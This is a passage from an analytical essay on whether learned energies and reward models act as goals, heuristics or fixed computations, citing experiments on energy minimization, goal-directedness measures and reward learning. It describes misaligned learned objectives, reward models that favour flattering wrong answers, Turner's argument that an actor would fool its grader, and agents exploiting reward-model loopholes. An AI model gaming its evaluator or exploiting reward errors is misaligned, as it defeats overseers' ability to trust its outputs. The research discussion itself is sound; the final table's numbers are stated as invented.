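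In that planner, the original score is fallible, and an added term does correct it. But the planner then minimizes the new total without any further check. The decoder also starts from the world model's prediction, so an error there can distort both parts of the score. If more terms are added, the same objection applies to whichever total the system finally minimizes.

Another answer is that an estimate can be wrong even if nothing detects the error. A thermometer that reads 30 degrees in a 20-degree room is wrong because of the room's actual temperature, even though the thermometer can't check or correct itself. Similarly, if one of the deep value networks of Gygli and colleagues predicts a quality of 0.9 for a mask whose true quality is 0.4, it has made an error by the standard used to train it. This is a fact about the network's history as well as its designers' wishes.

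I think this answer works where training used the energy's own values. It's much weaker for unrolled training, where the loss depends only on the final output. A parabola with its minimum in the wrong place had zero training loss, so it's hard to say what the parabola was a wrong estimate of.

A score can also fail the standard used in training without being a heuristic. In the maze example of Hubinger and colleagues, an agent trained to find doors learns to head for red things. Its objective is wrong by the training standard, yet they call it a misaligned objective, not a bad estimate of where the doors are. If failing that standard made a score a heuristic, every misaligned objective would be a heuristic, and the distinction between objectives and heuristics would be useless.

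The two descriptions are therefore compatible, because an energy can be an estimate relative to the standard used to train it and also the objective of the search that minimizes it. Calling it a heuristic describes something about a running system when another part of that system can overrule the estimate, as in AlphaZero. In a bare energy minimizer, the term mostly describes where E came from and how to recognize its errors.

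### The two roles of a reward model

Learned reward models have the same dual role. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y), which estimates how people would judge the response. Developers usually train it on human comparisons between responses, so that it gives higher scores to the ones people prefer.

They can use it to train a language model. If θ stands for the language model's weights, training looks for

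θ* = argmax over θ of 𝔼[r(x, y)], where the model with weights θ writes y

Here the reward model is the base objective, or the main part of it. After training, developers can delete the reward model without changing how the language model behaves.

They can also leave the language model's weights alone and use the reward model to rank its responses. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the system returns

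y* = argmax over j of r(x, yⱼ)

In this case the reward model is a criterion inside the running system, so it is an inner objective in the broad sense. It has the same function as the energy in the last step of Algorithm 2. Gladstone and colleagues also make this comparison, and they consider it an advantage that their method needs no external reward model.

Suppose the reward model gives 7 to a flattering wrong answer and 5 to a blunt correct one. If the reward model is used as a ranking criterion, the system returns the flattering answer whenever both are available, and installing a better reward model changes the behavior from the next prompt. If it is used as a base objective, training gradually makes the language model more inclined to flatter, and replacing the reward model afterward has no effect until developers retrain the language model. Training may also give the language model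 an objective of its own that differs from r, which ranking a fixed set of responses can't do.

An energy can change roles in the same way. LeCun proposes that an agent first search for a low-energy sequence of actions, then use the result as a target for training a policy module, which can later produce similar actions without searching. During the search, the energy is a selection criterion. During training, it helps define what the policy module should learn, though the module can fail to learn it.

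## When is the energy a goal that the system pursues?

The structural case for calling the energy a goal is that an energy minimizer contains an explicit score, it picks its output by lowering that score, and changing the score changes the output. In the toy system at the start, changing the weight from 2 to 3 makes the same descent loop return 2.625 instead of 1.75 after three steps for x = 1.

Being able to swap the score matters because it rules out systems that optimize only in name. In an online discussion of research on transformers that carry out gradient descent internally, one commenter distinguished a program that can differentiate any function from one that computes a single fixed function, which happens to be the derivative of another. The transformers could take gradient steps on a squared error, but nobody could have redirected them to a different loss. The commenter thought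 calling them optimizers was empty, since any program's outputs maximize some function. A hand-written descent loop avoids this objection because it will descend any smooth energy.

Another participant accepted that the transformers fitted the definition of an optimizer, but doubted that it mattered. A network might contain something that minimizes (x² − 2)², which amounts to finding a square root of 2, and "most functions are perfectly safe to optimize". On this view, the danger comes from objectives about what happens in the world. Someone replied that reserving the word "optimizer" for power-seeking systems would be a mistake, because it would exclude the training process itself. These positions are compatible. The structural case establishes that E is the objective of a search, just as (x² − 2)² is for the square-root finder. Whether E is also a goal worth worrying about depends on what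 E measures and on how the whole system responds to the world.

### Scoring an output and scoring its consequences

Suppose a system chooses the setting y of a heater on cold mornings. One version learned its energy from the records of a caretaker who always chose 3:

E_output(y) = (y − 3)²

Another version predicts the temperature that each setting will produce, 14 + 2y degrees, and scores its distance from 20 degrees:

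E_outcome(y) = (14 + 2y − 20)² = 4(y − 3)²

Both versions choose 3. The two energies are the same function of y apart from the factor of 4, so you couldn't tell from a plot which one is about temperature.

Then someone installs a weaker heater, which adds only one degree per setting. If the second version's predictor learns this, its energy becomes (14 + y − 20)², which is lowest at y = 6, and the room still reaches 20 degrees. The first version's energy is still lowest at y = 3, so the room reaches only 17 degrees even though the system has minimized its energy perfectly. If nobody updates the predictor, the second version also stays at 3, so in practice an energy about consequences can fail to adjust to a change just as an energy about outputs does.

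### Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this kind of change to propose a definition of an agent as a system that would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects. The definition builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. A firm sets its price to make a profit, and would set another price if it learned that its customers had changed. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water well, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

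Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but because of ice it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse reached its chosen side only 25% of the time, these probabilities would swap, and a mouse that learned about the change would start going left.

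To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues separate ordinary variables, such as the mouse's choice or its position, from mechanisms, which determine how each variable depends on the others. The mechanism of a choice is the rule by which the system makes it. A variable D counts as a decision, and a variable U as its utility, if two conditions hold:

1. The rule for D changes when the mechanism of U changes, even if U no longer affects anything else.
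2. That response disappears if D no longer affects anything.

The cheese satisfies both conditions, but the mouse's position doesn't, because position matters to the mouse only as a means to the cheese. If getting the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse was, the mouse would have no reason to respond to the ice.

Under this definition, a thermostat alone isn't an agent. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies that come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The policy usually won't adapt once its weights are fixed, so the agent is the training process plus the policy. They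 regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

A bare energy minimizer with fixed weights therefore usually fails the test for variables in the outside world, but it passes if we include the energy E itself as a variable. Replacing E changes how the loop chooses y, even if nothing else depends on the value of E. If y no longer affected E, the gradient would be zero and replacing E would make no difference. Both conditions hold, so the loop counts as a decision-maker whose utility is −E.

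Kenton and colleagues analyze a similar arrangement, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts the reward for each. They treat the actor's utility as the critic's prediction for the chosen action, while the critic's utility depends on how closely that prediction matches the real reward. The actor therefore responds to a change in the real reward only through the critic's predictions. Suppose the critic predicts 5 for one action and 3 for another, so the actor takes the first. If that action stops producing any reward, the actor will keep taking it until the critic learns to rate it below the other.

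Such a system may still be trying to influence the world. Kenton and colleagues describe a seemingly reasonable diagram of the same setup that doesn't show the actor as a separate agent. A reader of that diagram would wrongly infer that nothing in the system has a reason to influence the reward. A coarser diagram, which treats the actor and critic as one agent, correctly shows that this agent has such a reason. For an energy minimizer, the corresponding unit is the loop together with the process that trains E. If that process adjusts E according to the outputs' effects on the world, the combination can pursue a result that the loop alone has no information about.

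An energy can also reflect the consequences of a system's outputs through its training data. Another of their examples is a recommender system that scores articles by predicted clicks, using a model of the user's original opinions. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, had earlier proposed this design with others to remove any incentive to change people's opinions. But if developers fit the click predictor to data from past users who clicked more after an article made their views more extreme, its predictions will already reflect that effect. If people reacted to articles differently, the data would differ, and so would the recommendations. So although the score is formally a function of an article and the user's original opinions, the system can still influence later opinions in a goal-directed way.

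### Does a goal help predict the behavior?

Dennett's own account, usually called the intentional stance, is more permissive, because it holds that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps predict what the system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

The idea is to compare two predictions of a system's behavior. One assumes that it chooses at random among its options. The other assumes that it tends to choose options with high utility U, and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision d in situation s, that gives the probabilities

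p_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β𝔼[U | d, s])

where β measures how reliably the system optimizes. If there are n options, then

MEG = max over β of 𝔼[log p_β(d | s) + log n]

where the average is over what the system really does. A mouse that heads toward visible cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the most possible with two options.

Some features of MEG suit energies well. Multiplying the utility by a constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change MEG, which helps because energies have arbitrary units. Because β may be negative, a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, so MEG can show that a system's behavior depends on a quantity but not whether the system pursues or avoids it. MEG is always zero for a utility that the system's decisions can't affect.

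Utilities over a system's own outputs are too easy to satisfy. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, a utility that rewards exactly those outputs predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, and say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. The squared-distance energy that turns any feedforward network into an energy minimizer is such a utility with the sign reversed. Both an energy minimizer and a lookup table can therefore get the highest possible score for their outputs.

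MEG can also be low for the energy that a system actually uses. The system that used the parabola with its minimum at 4/3 returned 1 because its search stopped after two steps. Suppose that the only possible outputs are 2/3, 1 and 4/3. Their energies are in the ratio 4 : 1 : 0, so a prediction based on the energy never makes 1 the single most likely output. It favors 4/3 if it assumes that the system seeks low energy, and 2/3 if it assumes the reverse. With the best choice of β, it gives the real output, 1, a probability of 36%, hardly better than the 33% from random guessing. The energy's MEG is therefore 0.09, while a utility that favors 1 scores 1.10. The energy is the objective on the structural account, but on Dennett's account the system is better described as aiming at 1.

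Experiments by MacDermott and colleagues show a related effect in a small grid where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the goal-directedness of optimal policies at each size. Goal-directedness toward the stated reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But when they used a neural network to find the utility that best predicted the behavior, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agents always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted their behavior better than the reward for which they were optimal.

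MEG also cannot determine how far along a chain of effects a goal lies. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence a result only through some intermediate variable, it will score at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the result. For example, if the heater affects people's comfort only through the temperature, a system that aims at comfort will score at least as high for temperature as for comfort.

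These two formal accounts differ on frozen systems. MEG measures behavior under the observed conditions, so a frozen policy can score highly. Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen under changed conditions, which is closer to what matters for safety. MacDermott and colleagues object that the answer depends on which variables the modeler labels as mechanisms. For example, the same mouse counts as an agent in one version of the causal model but not in another. MEG's score also depends on which variables people choose as possible targets.

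*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It finds conceptual and technical faults in MEG, and argues that looking inside a network for goals also has problems, since researchers would be searching for objectives they haven't specified. In an energy minimizer, they at least know where the explicit objective is. The answer does depend on which variables we choose, but I don't think that makes the question hopeless. "Does this system act for the sake of the room temperature?" has a much clearer answer than "does this system have goals?", and the heater example suggests an experiment that would answer it.

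### Selection and control

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control*, a response to the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, divides optimization into two kinds. In selection, a process such as simulated annealing constructs candidates, gets direct feedback on each one's quality, and outputs one. Trying a candidate doesn't change the quality of the others, and only the final choice matters. In control, a system acts in a world where it gets only one path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly several routes and keep the best. Each move changes which moves are available later, and feedback on the whole path comes too late to use.

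Demski points out that Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer covers selection but not control. A thermostat, a plant or a missile may steer toward a result by sensing and correcting, without comparing alternatives. A missile might even have a simple model of its target's movements and still plan by formula instead of search. Demski thinks systems become "agent-like" at some point before they contain a search, so the absence of a search doesn't show that a system has no goal.

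Energy minimization looks like plain selection, because the loop can compute the energy of any y, and visiting one y doesn't change the energy of another. Gradient descent evaluates only nearby candidates, but on Demski's account that doesn't make it control, because the search can still try the others. But he also describes choosing the next candidate as a control problem inside the search, since each evaluation uses computation. This description fits unrolled training well. If a search takes three steps, can't backtrack, and was scored in training only on where it ended up, then training has shaped it to steer y to a destination in one attempt, whether or not the energy is lowest there.

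To pursue a goal in the world, a system has to use selection, which is searching among options it can discard, for control, which is taking actions it can't undo. A chess program considers thousands of moves and can discard any of them, but it can't take back the move it plays. Demski compares this difference to that between a map and a territory. The search does well if it finds an option that scores highly in the program's model, and the program does well if that option works in the real game. An energy function evaluates options within a model, and it becomes relevant to the real world when somebody connects its minimizer to actions, especially if the results of those actions come back as new inputs.

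Demski suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system more than two kinds of system, and says he is still somewhat confused about them.

### A robot that minimizes an energy over actions

Robotics is a good place to apply these accounts, because there the output really is an action. *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (2021) trains robots to imitate demonstrations. An ordinary imitation policy is a network that maps an observation o straight to an action a. This method instead learns an energy and chooses

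â = argmin over a of E(o, a)

*Towards Improving Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via MCMC Methods* (2024) explains that the robot's software looks for this action at run time by sampling or gradient descent. An energy can be low for several different actions, which helps if half of the demonstrators go left around an obstacle and half go right. *Revisiting Energy Based Models as Policies* (2023) argues for energies partly because they can represent such mixed behavior and are easy to combine.

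The training loss determines what the energy is about. *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* uses the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, as *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies* (2022) sets out:

loss = −log p(a | o)

Low energy means high probability here, so the loss gives demonstrated actions lower energy than other actions for the same observation. The loss has no term for an action's consequences. An action that a demonstrator took by mistake gets low energy, and a better action that nobody demonstrated may get high energy.

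Suppose such a robot has learned to push a block to a target, and somebody moves the block halfway through. The robot will often push it from its new position, because the new camera image resembles images from other demonstrations. Someone watching would say the robot wants the block on the target, and MEG might well measure its behavior as directed toward that goal. Now suppose somebody reverses the motors. The energy function is the same, so in any given situation the robot issues the same command as before, which now pushes the wrong way. Human demonstrators would notice and compensate, and a robot trained on their new demonstrations would compensate too. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the agent is therefore the whole system of demonstrators, training process and robot, and the robot's fixed energy function isn't a goal about the block.

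A planner that predicts futures behaves differently, and *Towards Improving Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via MCMC Methods* uses one to produce its demonstrations. The planner runs a physics simulator from a starting state, adds up the distances between the simulated states and a goal state, and changes the actions by gradient descent to reduce the total. This also minimizes an energy over actions, but the energy of an action depends on where the simulator predicts it will lead. If someone reverses the motors and updates the simulator to match, the planner reverses its commands at once, with no new demonstrations.

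An imitation energy trained on that planner's output would reproduce many of its actions but not its reason for choosing them. Researchers sometimes describe a related difference as one between direct and amortized optimization. Direct optimization searches for a good output each time a question arrives. Amortized optimization does the searching in advance, so that a network trained on good outputs can later produce similar ones without searching again. The imitating robot combines the two. It directly optimizes its energy at run time, which makes it look more like the planner than it is, but the work of finding actions that move the block to the target happened earlier, when somebody made the demonstrations.

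The table below applies the criteria to four systems, each with fixed energy weights. The verdicts on adaptation apply to the running system, excluding its training process.

| System | What the energy scores | Adapts if its outputs have different effects? | Does a goal help predict it? | Selection or control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | How well a prediction fits the preceding text | No | Trivially for its own output; no clear case for effects on readers | Selection for each token; the chosen tokens then become input |
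| Image denoising | How well a clean image fits a noisy one | No | Trivially for its own output | Selection |
| Robot trained by imitation | How closely an action matches what demonstrators did | No, unless people retrain it on new demonstrations | Often, for the task, in familiar conditions | Selection inside control |
| Planner with a predictive model | How good the predicted future is | Yes, if its model learns of the change | Often, including in changed conditions | Selection inside control |

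Next-token prediction is more complicated than denoising because generated text feeds back into the system. The models of Gladstone and colleagues run a separate minimization for each prediction, and each energy measures only how well that prediction fits its context. A token can therefore change what the system does for the next thousand tokens, but the energy used to select it doesn't account for that effect. Text produced over many steps may still look goal-directed, for instance when the model imitates a person who has a plan, but the energy minimized at each step doesn't measure progress on that plan.

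The energy is most plausibly a goal in the planner, where it is about the world, the system uses it to choose actions, and those choices change appropriately when the world changes. The learned energy may be the function that scores predicted futures. But if a programmer wrote that function and only the model that makes the predictions is learned, the learned part resembles a belief and the goal is hand-written.

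### Valuing a result and valuing its evaluation

Even a planner that scores futures with a learned evaluator may not have the goal its designers intended. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against a common design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. Designers who want diamonds might train the grader to estimate how many diamonds a plan will produce, and train the actor to find plans with high grades. Turner objected that an actor that fully succeeds at this is aligned to grades, not diamonds, so it would value any plan that gets a high grade by fooling the grader.

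For example, suppose a mining plan would produce 10 diamonds and gets a grade of 10. Another plan would produce none, but its description exploits a flaw in the grader and gets a grade of 1,000. A search over all plans for the highest grade returns the second plan. This would happen even if the grader were accurate on nearly every plan anyone would think of, because the search selects the plans that the grader overrates most. Turner was about 95% confident that people will not train a grader that can withstand an actor of similar intelligence.

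Turner illustrated the alternative with two imaginary children. The first cares about doing what his mother would evaluate as working hard, which gives him a reason to look for ways to deceive her. The second cares about working hard. On his way into school, he hears his friends discussing a video game, predicts that the conversation will distract him in math class, and finds an excuse to leave. He evaluates his options, but a high evaluation is a by-product of finding a good way to get his work done, rather than his goal. Turner therefore doesn't object to planning, or to comparing a few plans and choosing the one that seems best.

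A descent loop closely resembles the first child. It has access only to E, not to diamonds or hard work, and it follows the gradient that lowers E fastest, whether that improves the plan or exploits an error. The resemblance is limited because the loop has no desire to deceive anyone and cannot plan to tamper with E. But Turner's argument doesn't depend on tampering. If plans were graded by how highly Einstein would rate them after long thought, the actor would look for plans that would mislead Einstein.

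One objection is that the argument would also apply to graders that are safe to maximize. For example, a grader could give 1 to a single harmless plan, such as sitting in a chair and chewing gum in a specified way, and 0 to everything else. Turner conceded the point and narrowed his claim. He wrote that nobody knows how to build a system that maximizes over real-world plans, finds one that people couldn't have specified themselves, and reliably gets what they wanted. He also expected little trouble when there are few possible actions. By the same reasoning, a search has almost nothing to exploit in an energy over six image labels but a great deal in one over long plans.

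Others have pointed out that wanting a million dollars is different from wanting to believe you have a million dollars. Someone who wants the money could think of a plan to deceive themselves, but would reject it because it doesn't lead to any money. Similarly, a planner that scores predicted futures with its current evaluator can give a bad score to a plan to rewrite that evaluator so it always reports success, because the plan leads to a future without diamonds. This answers the worry about self-deception but not the worry about the mining plan, because the current evaluator is already wrong about the future that the mining plan leads to.

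A more practical reply is that direct optimization is sometimes unavoidable. If a system has no good behavior to imitate and can't learn a task through repeated practice, it has to search using a model of the world and a learned standard of success. Turner disagrees that this requires looking for the highest-scoring plan, since a system can also use its evaluations to decide which plans to consider and when to stop. In an energy minimizer, hand-written code controls much of this, including where the search starts, how many steps it takes and how many candidates it compares. Two systems with the same energy function can therefore differ in how far they pursue low energy at the expense of what the energy is supposed to track.

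## What evidence would decide between the readings?

An unmodified trained system often fits all three readings. The readings lead to different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes only one thing, such as the optimizer, the starting point, the energy or the inputs. Researchers have run experiments close to four of the five tests below, usually to improve performance rather than to find out what an energy is. The last test, a maze experiment, is hypothetical.

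### Replace the optimizer and keep the energy

Suppose an experimenter freezes the weights of E and replaces the descent loop with a different search. If the energy is a goal, the new search should return the same sort of answer as the old one whenever it reaches an equally low energy. If the energy is a scoring heuristic, the answers should mostly agree, but a stronger search should find more bad answers to which E assigns too low an energy. If the energy is only a way of writing a feedforward computation, there is no reason to expect the new search to end near the old answers, even if it reaches a far lower energy.

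*The Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method*, by Amos and Yarats, compared two optimizers in a curve-fitting experiment. A single neural network supplied the energy, and the system had to learn y = x sin(x) for x between 0 and 2π. One version unrolled ten gradient descent steps of size 0.1. The other unrolled ten rounds of the cross-entropy method, which draws 100 candidates from a bell curve, fits a new bell curve to roughly the ten with the lowest energy, and repeats. Both searches started at y = 0, and both versions used the same squared-error loss.

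Amos and Yarats trained one version of an energy model with gradient descent and another with the cross-entropy method. Both reached the same training loss, but only the cross-entropy version had energy minima near the target curve. When they changed the number of optimization steps after training, the descent version's predictions quickly moved away from the curve. The feedforward reading fits the descent version well, but no one could have learned this from its accuracy.

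Amos and Yarats trained a separate energy function for each optimizer and didn't swap the optimizers afterward, so this isn't quite the test. They also warn that the cross-entropy method can overfit to its own settings in less obvious ways.

Two later papers help explain the difference. *NOVAS* reran the experiment with the original code and added another sampling method. The energy had its minimum in the right place even when training traced the error back through only the last of the ten rounds, so training didn't need to shape the whole path. In *LEO*, the minima were misplaced even after unrolling Gauss–Newton, a method that uses curvature to take better steps, so faster descent didn't fix the problem. A sampling method probably does better because it compares candidates across a region, so the energy has to rank that whole region sensibly.

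Oarga and Du (2025), in *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, came closer to a real exchange of search procedures. They ran six procedures on the problem of placing four queens on a 4×4 chessboard so that none attacks another, and collected 100 boards from each. Five were standard samplers, including the one normally used with this kind of training, and each found between 5 and 12 correct boards. The sixth, their own parallel energy minimization, found 99. It keeps eight candidates, copies those with low energy, drops those with high energy, adds noise and takes a gradient step.

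Having eight candidates gives the search an advantage, but not enough to explain the result. If one run of the best standard sampler succeeds 12% of the time, eight independent runs should have about a 64% chance of at least one success, and someone would still have to recognize the successful run. The energy's values must therefore have helped the search. If the energy function were a feedforward computation tied to its usual procedure, there would be no reason to expect it to work best with a different one.

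Someone who tried only the five standard samplers might have concluded that the energy was useless. An experimenter should therefore record each answer's energy as well as its quality. If the new optimizer ends at a higher energy than the old one, it has failed to minimize, and the result is little evidence about E. If it ends at a lower energy but gives a worse answer, the fault is in E.

Roketlishvili, Semenov and colleagues (2026), in *Convex Compositional Reasoning Models*, use networks whose energy is convex in y, so optimizers can't get stuck in a valley above the lowest one. Any competent optimizer then reaches the same energy, though not necessarily the same answer. The 4-queens puzzle, for example, has two solutions, with queens in columns 2, 4, 1, 3 or in columns 3, 1, 4, 2, reading down the rows. If both have the lowest possible energy, convexity means that an equal mixture of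 the two boards has it too. Rounding each row of the mixture separately might put queens in column 2 of the first row and column 1 of the second, where they attack each other. The researchers add a small random tilt to break such ties, but they note that minimizing the energy perfectly doesn't guarantee a valid answer.

### Change the starting point

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, call a repeated computation path independent if it ends in the same behavior wherever it starts. Repeating x ← x + 1 is path dependent, because the result depends on the first value and on the number of repeats. Repeating x ← (x + 1)/2 always leads to 1. They measured this property in equilibrium models with the following procedure, which they call the asymptotic alignment score:

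1. Run the network on two inputs from its usual start, often a list of zeros, and record the state in which each run ends.
2. Run it again on each input, starting from the end state of the other input.
3. Compare the two end states for each input by the cosine of the angle between them, and average the results.

In practice they exchange end states within larger batches. A score of 1 means the end states point in exactly the same direction. The test is fairly demanding because each new run starts from a finished answer to a different problem.

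As a check on the score, an optimizer searched for starts that would lead a network to a different result. One network, trained on 9×9 mazes and tested on 13×13 mazes, scored 0.32 and was 87% accurate from its usual start, but its accuracy fell to zero from the starts the optimizer found. Another maze network scored 1.00 and stayed at 100% accuracy throughout. Two networks that tracked whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones showed the same contrast, with the weaker one falling from 67% to zero.

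For the low-scoring networks, the usual starting point was evidently part of the computation, as the feedforward reading would predict. Training can reduce this dependence. When Anil and colleagues retrained twelve networks with random starting points for half of the examples, and separately with random numbers of steps, both changes made the networks more path independent. Anil and colleagues also found that path-independent networks gained more accuracy from extra steps.

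If a learned energy function is a goal, searches from different starting points should end at similarly low energies, and at the same answer if only one is right. A scoring heuristic should behave the same way, except that some searches will end at isolated errors. So this test can count against a computation tied to one starting point, but it can't distinguish a goal from a heuristic.

Searches with different starting points and solvers can also agree for the wrong reasons. If the energy is the squared distance from a finished answer f(x), every search leads to f(x), and if the minimum is in the wrong place, the searches agree perfectly on a wrong answer. The networks that Anil and colleagues tested have no energy function. After training one maze network, they changed its solver from plain repetition to Broyden's method, which estimates slopes to jump toward a fixed point. Its accuracy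 was 99.98% with one solver and 99.97% with the other, although neither settled at a fixed point and the two ended in different cycles. A system can therefore stay accurate when its starting point and solver change without minimizing an explicit energy function.

A poor score can mislead too, because if an energy has two right answers, some starts should reach one and some the other. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so it treats the answers (1, 1) and (3, 3) as identical. That may be harmless for a hidden state, but it is wrong for a pair of predicted temperatures. For an energy minimizer, it makes more sense to report the energy of each answer and the distance between them. Two different answers with equally low energy suggest that E permits both. If one has a much higher energy, the search probably got stuck.

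### Add, remove or edit energies

If behavior depends on the energy as a criterion, changing the criterion should change the whole answer in a predictable way. Composing energies is a large-scale test of this. Oarga and Du trained an energy on the eight rows of one solved 8-queens board. To solve the full puzzle, they added copies of that energy for every row, column and diagonal, and searched for a board with a low total. Of 100 boards, 97 were valid. The best other method, trained on the same board, produced 41 valid boards.

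The row energy contained no information about how rows relate to one another. Summing the energies produced the combined requirement, and the search followed it. This is hard to explain if the energy is a computation that only works on its original task.

The result depended heavily on how training shaped the energy. Oarga and Du combined a loss on the energy's slope with a contrastive loss on its values. The same search found 6 valid boards out of 100 after training with the slope loss alone, and none with the contrastive loss alone.

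They also composed energies for 3-SAT, a puzzle that asks for a true or false value for each variable so that every clause, such as "A or not B or C", holds. They trained the energy on single clauses, then added 91 copies together to solve problems with 20 variables. This solved 57 problems out of 100. Their main reported result, 91 problems solved, came after further training on complete problems, so composition alone doesn't account for it. Even without that training, the answers satisfied 99.5% of the clauses, or all but about half a clause per problem on average, so the search was following the energies closely even when it
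 didn't solve the puzzle.

On problems with 50 variables and 218 clauses, the further-trained system solved 43 out of 100. Larger sums give small errors more chances to matter. Roketlishvili and colleagues prove a condition for their convex models under which an answer is certain to be valid:

2Δ + δ < γ

The search is guaranteed to return a valid answer if 2Δ + δ < γ, where Δ is the largest error in the total energy, δ is how far above the minimum the search stops, and γ is the gap in an error-free energy between its minimum and the best invalid answer. Suppose γ is 2, δ is 0.1 and each constraint's energy may be wrong by 0.01. With 91 constraints, Δ is at most 0.91 and the left side is at most 1.92, so the answer is guaranteed to be valid. With 218 constraints, the left side could reach 4.46, so the guarantee no longer holds. One would expect a scoring heuristic to accumulate errors in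 this way.

Adding energies can also trap the search. The energy (y² − 1)² is lowest at both 1 and −1. Adding 0.2y leaves a single lowest point at about −1.02, where the total is −0.20. But gradient descent with small steps from y = 2 stops at about 0.97, where the total is 0.20. The edit changed which answer has the lowest energy, but the search didn't reach that answer because it never crossed the hump between the two valleys. Roketlishvili and colleagues prove that sums of unrestricted energies can contain stable wrong answers like this one, and Oarga and Du keep many candidates partly to escape them.

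Most of this work adds energies to solve bigger problems. Removing or editing one could be a sharper test of what produces the behavior, and 4-queens is a good place to try it. Without the diagonal energies, all 24 boards with one queen in each row and column should be equally acceptable, but only two of them solve the original puzzle. If the search samples the 24 evenly, about 8% of the boards it returns should solve the original puzzle. If nearly all of them still do, something other than the written sum of energies must be producing the solutions, perhaps a board that the network memorized.

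An experimenter could instead add an energy term that forbids column 2 in the first row, which rules out one of the two solutions. The solutions have no square in common, so the search has to move all four queens to reach the other, even though the edit restricts only the first. This guards against mistaking any change in output for evidence of an objective, because an edit that simply disturbed the output would move the first queen and leave an invalid board.

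Both the goal reading and the heuristic reading predict that the other three queens will move.

### Plot energy against true quality

Where people can measure an answer's quality independently, they can compare that quality with the energy across many candidate answers. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) did this for learned rewards in nine video games. The reward models learned from pairs of short clips, and either a person or a program had picked the better clip in each pair. The program always chose according to the game's real score, which the agent couldn't see.

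They then plotted the learned reward for a stretch of play against the real score for the same stretch. If the two agree apart from scale and a constant, the points lie on a straight line. In the racing game Enduro, the points roughly did. In Q\*bert, the model trained on human choices missed fine differences over 25 steps of play, but over 1,000 steps it tracked the score well. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model trained on the program's choices matched the score and the one trained on human choices didn't, partly because people had marked the agent down for dying, which the game's score doesn't do.

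For Montezuma's Revenge, then, some of the points off the line came from a different standard rather than a bad estimate. In another case that Ibarz and colleagues describe, annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, and the resulting rewards trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behavior.

The plot also failed as a safety check. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed. The plot for Montezuma's Revenge had looked good, but it showed only the choices of an agent that had already learned to play well, and such an agent probably seldom did the things that exposed the loopholes.

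In these experiments the reward model trained an agent, so it was a base objective. Amos and Yarats saw a similar failure with a reward model inside a planner for simulated robots. They trained the planner on recorded data, but when they ran it, it soon reached situations outside that data and lost control. It seemed to have found "holes" where the reward model predicted too much reward. A plot of the recorded data would have had no points in those holes.

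An experimenter plotting an energy should take candidates from several sources: random answers, slightly damaged correct answers, and the results of both ordinary and much stronger searches. If the energy was trained by unrolled optimization, each question needs its own plot, because adding a different constant to the energy for each input doesn't change the loss. The points don't need to form a straight line, because a minimizer only needs better answers to have lower energy. For example, if four answers of rising quality have energies of 8, 4, 2 and 1, their order is correct even though the points lie on a curve.

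The most informative evidence is bad answers with low energy. These should serve a common aim if the energy is a goal, and look unrelated to one another if it is a heuristic. In a feedforward computation, energy may track quality near the usual path but be unrelated to it elsewhere.

Sorting errors into "common aim" and "miscellany" requires judgment, and people readily see patterns in a handful of failures. It would be better to guess the common feature from half of the bad answers and test the guess on the rest. Even a feature that passes this test may only be a consistent mistake. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when they stopped collecting new comparisons, and Amos and Yarats made more progress by gathering new data while the planner learned. Errors that go away like this can be described as estimation errors, but retraining can also correct a misaligned objective.

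### Break a correlation that held in training

A hypothetical experiment could adapt the maze task of Anil and colleagues, in which a picture shows black walls, a red starting square and a green finishing square, and the output is the best path between the two squares. In every training maze, the designers would put a white cross on the green square, and they would train an energy function to favor the shortest path to the cross. The training data would then fit "go to the cross" and "go to green" equally well.

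In 100 test mazes, they would put the cross on a blue square and an unmarked green square elsewhere, at the same distance from the start. They would then sort the outputs into unbroken paths to the cross, unbroken paths to the green square, and everything else, such as paths through walls. Finally they would repeat the test with ten times as many starting points and return the lowest-energy path each time. The numbers in this table are invented to show two possible outcomes:

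| System and search | Paths to the cross | Paths to the green square | Broken or incomplete paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, normal search | 6 | 82 | 12 |
| System A, ten times the starts | 3 | 94 | 3 |
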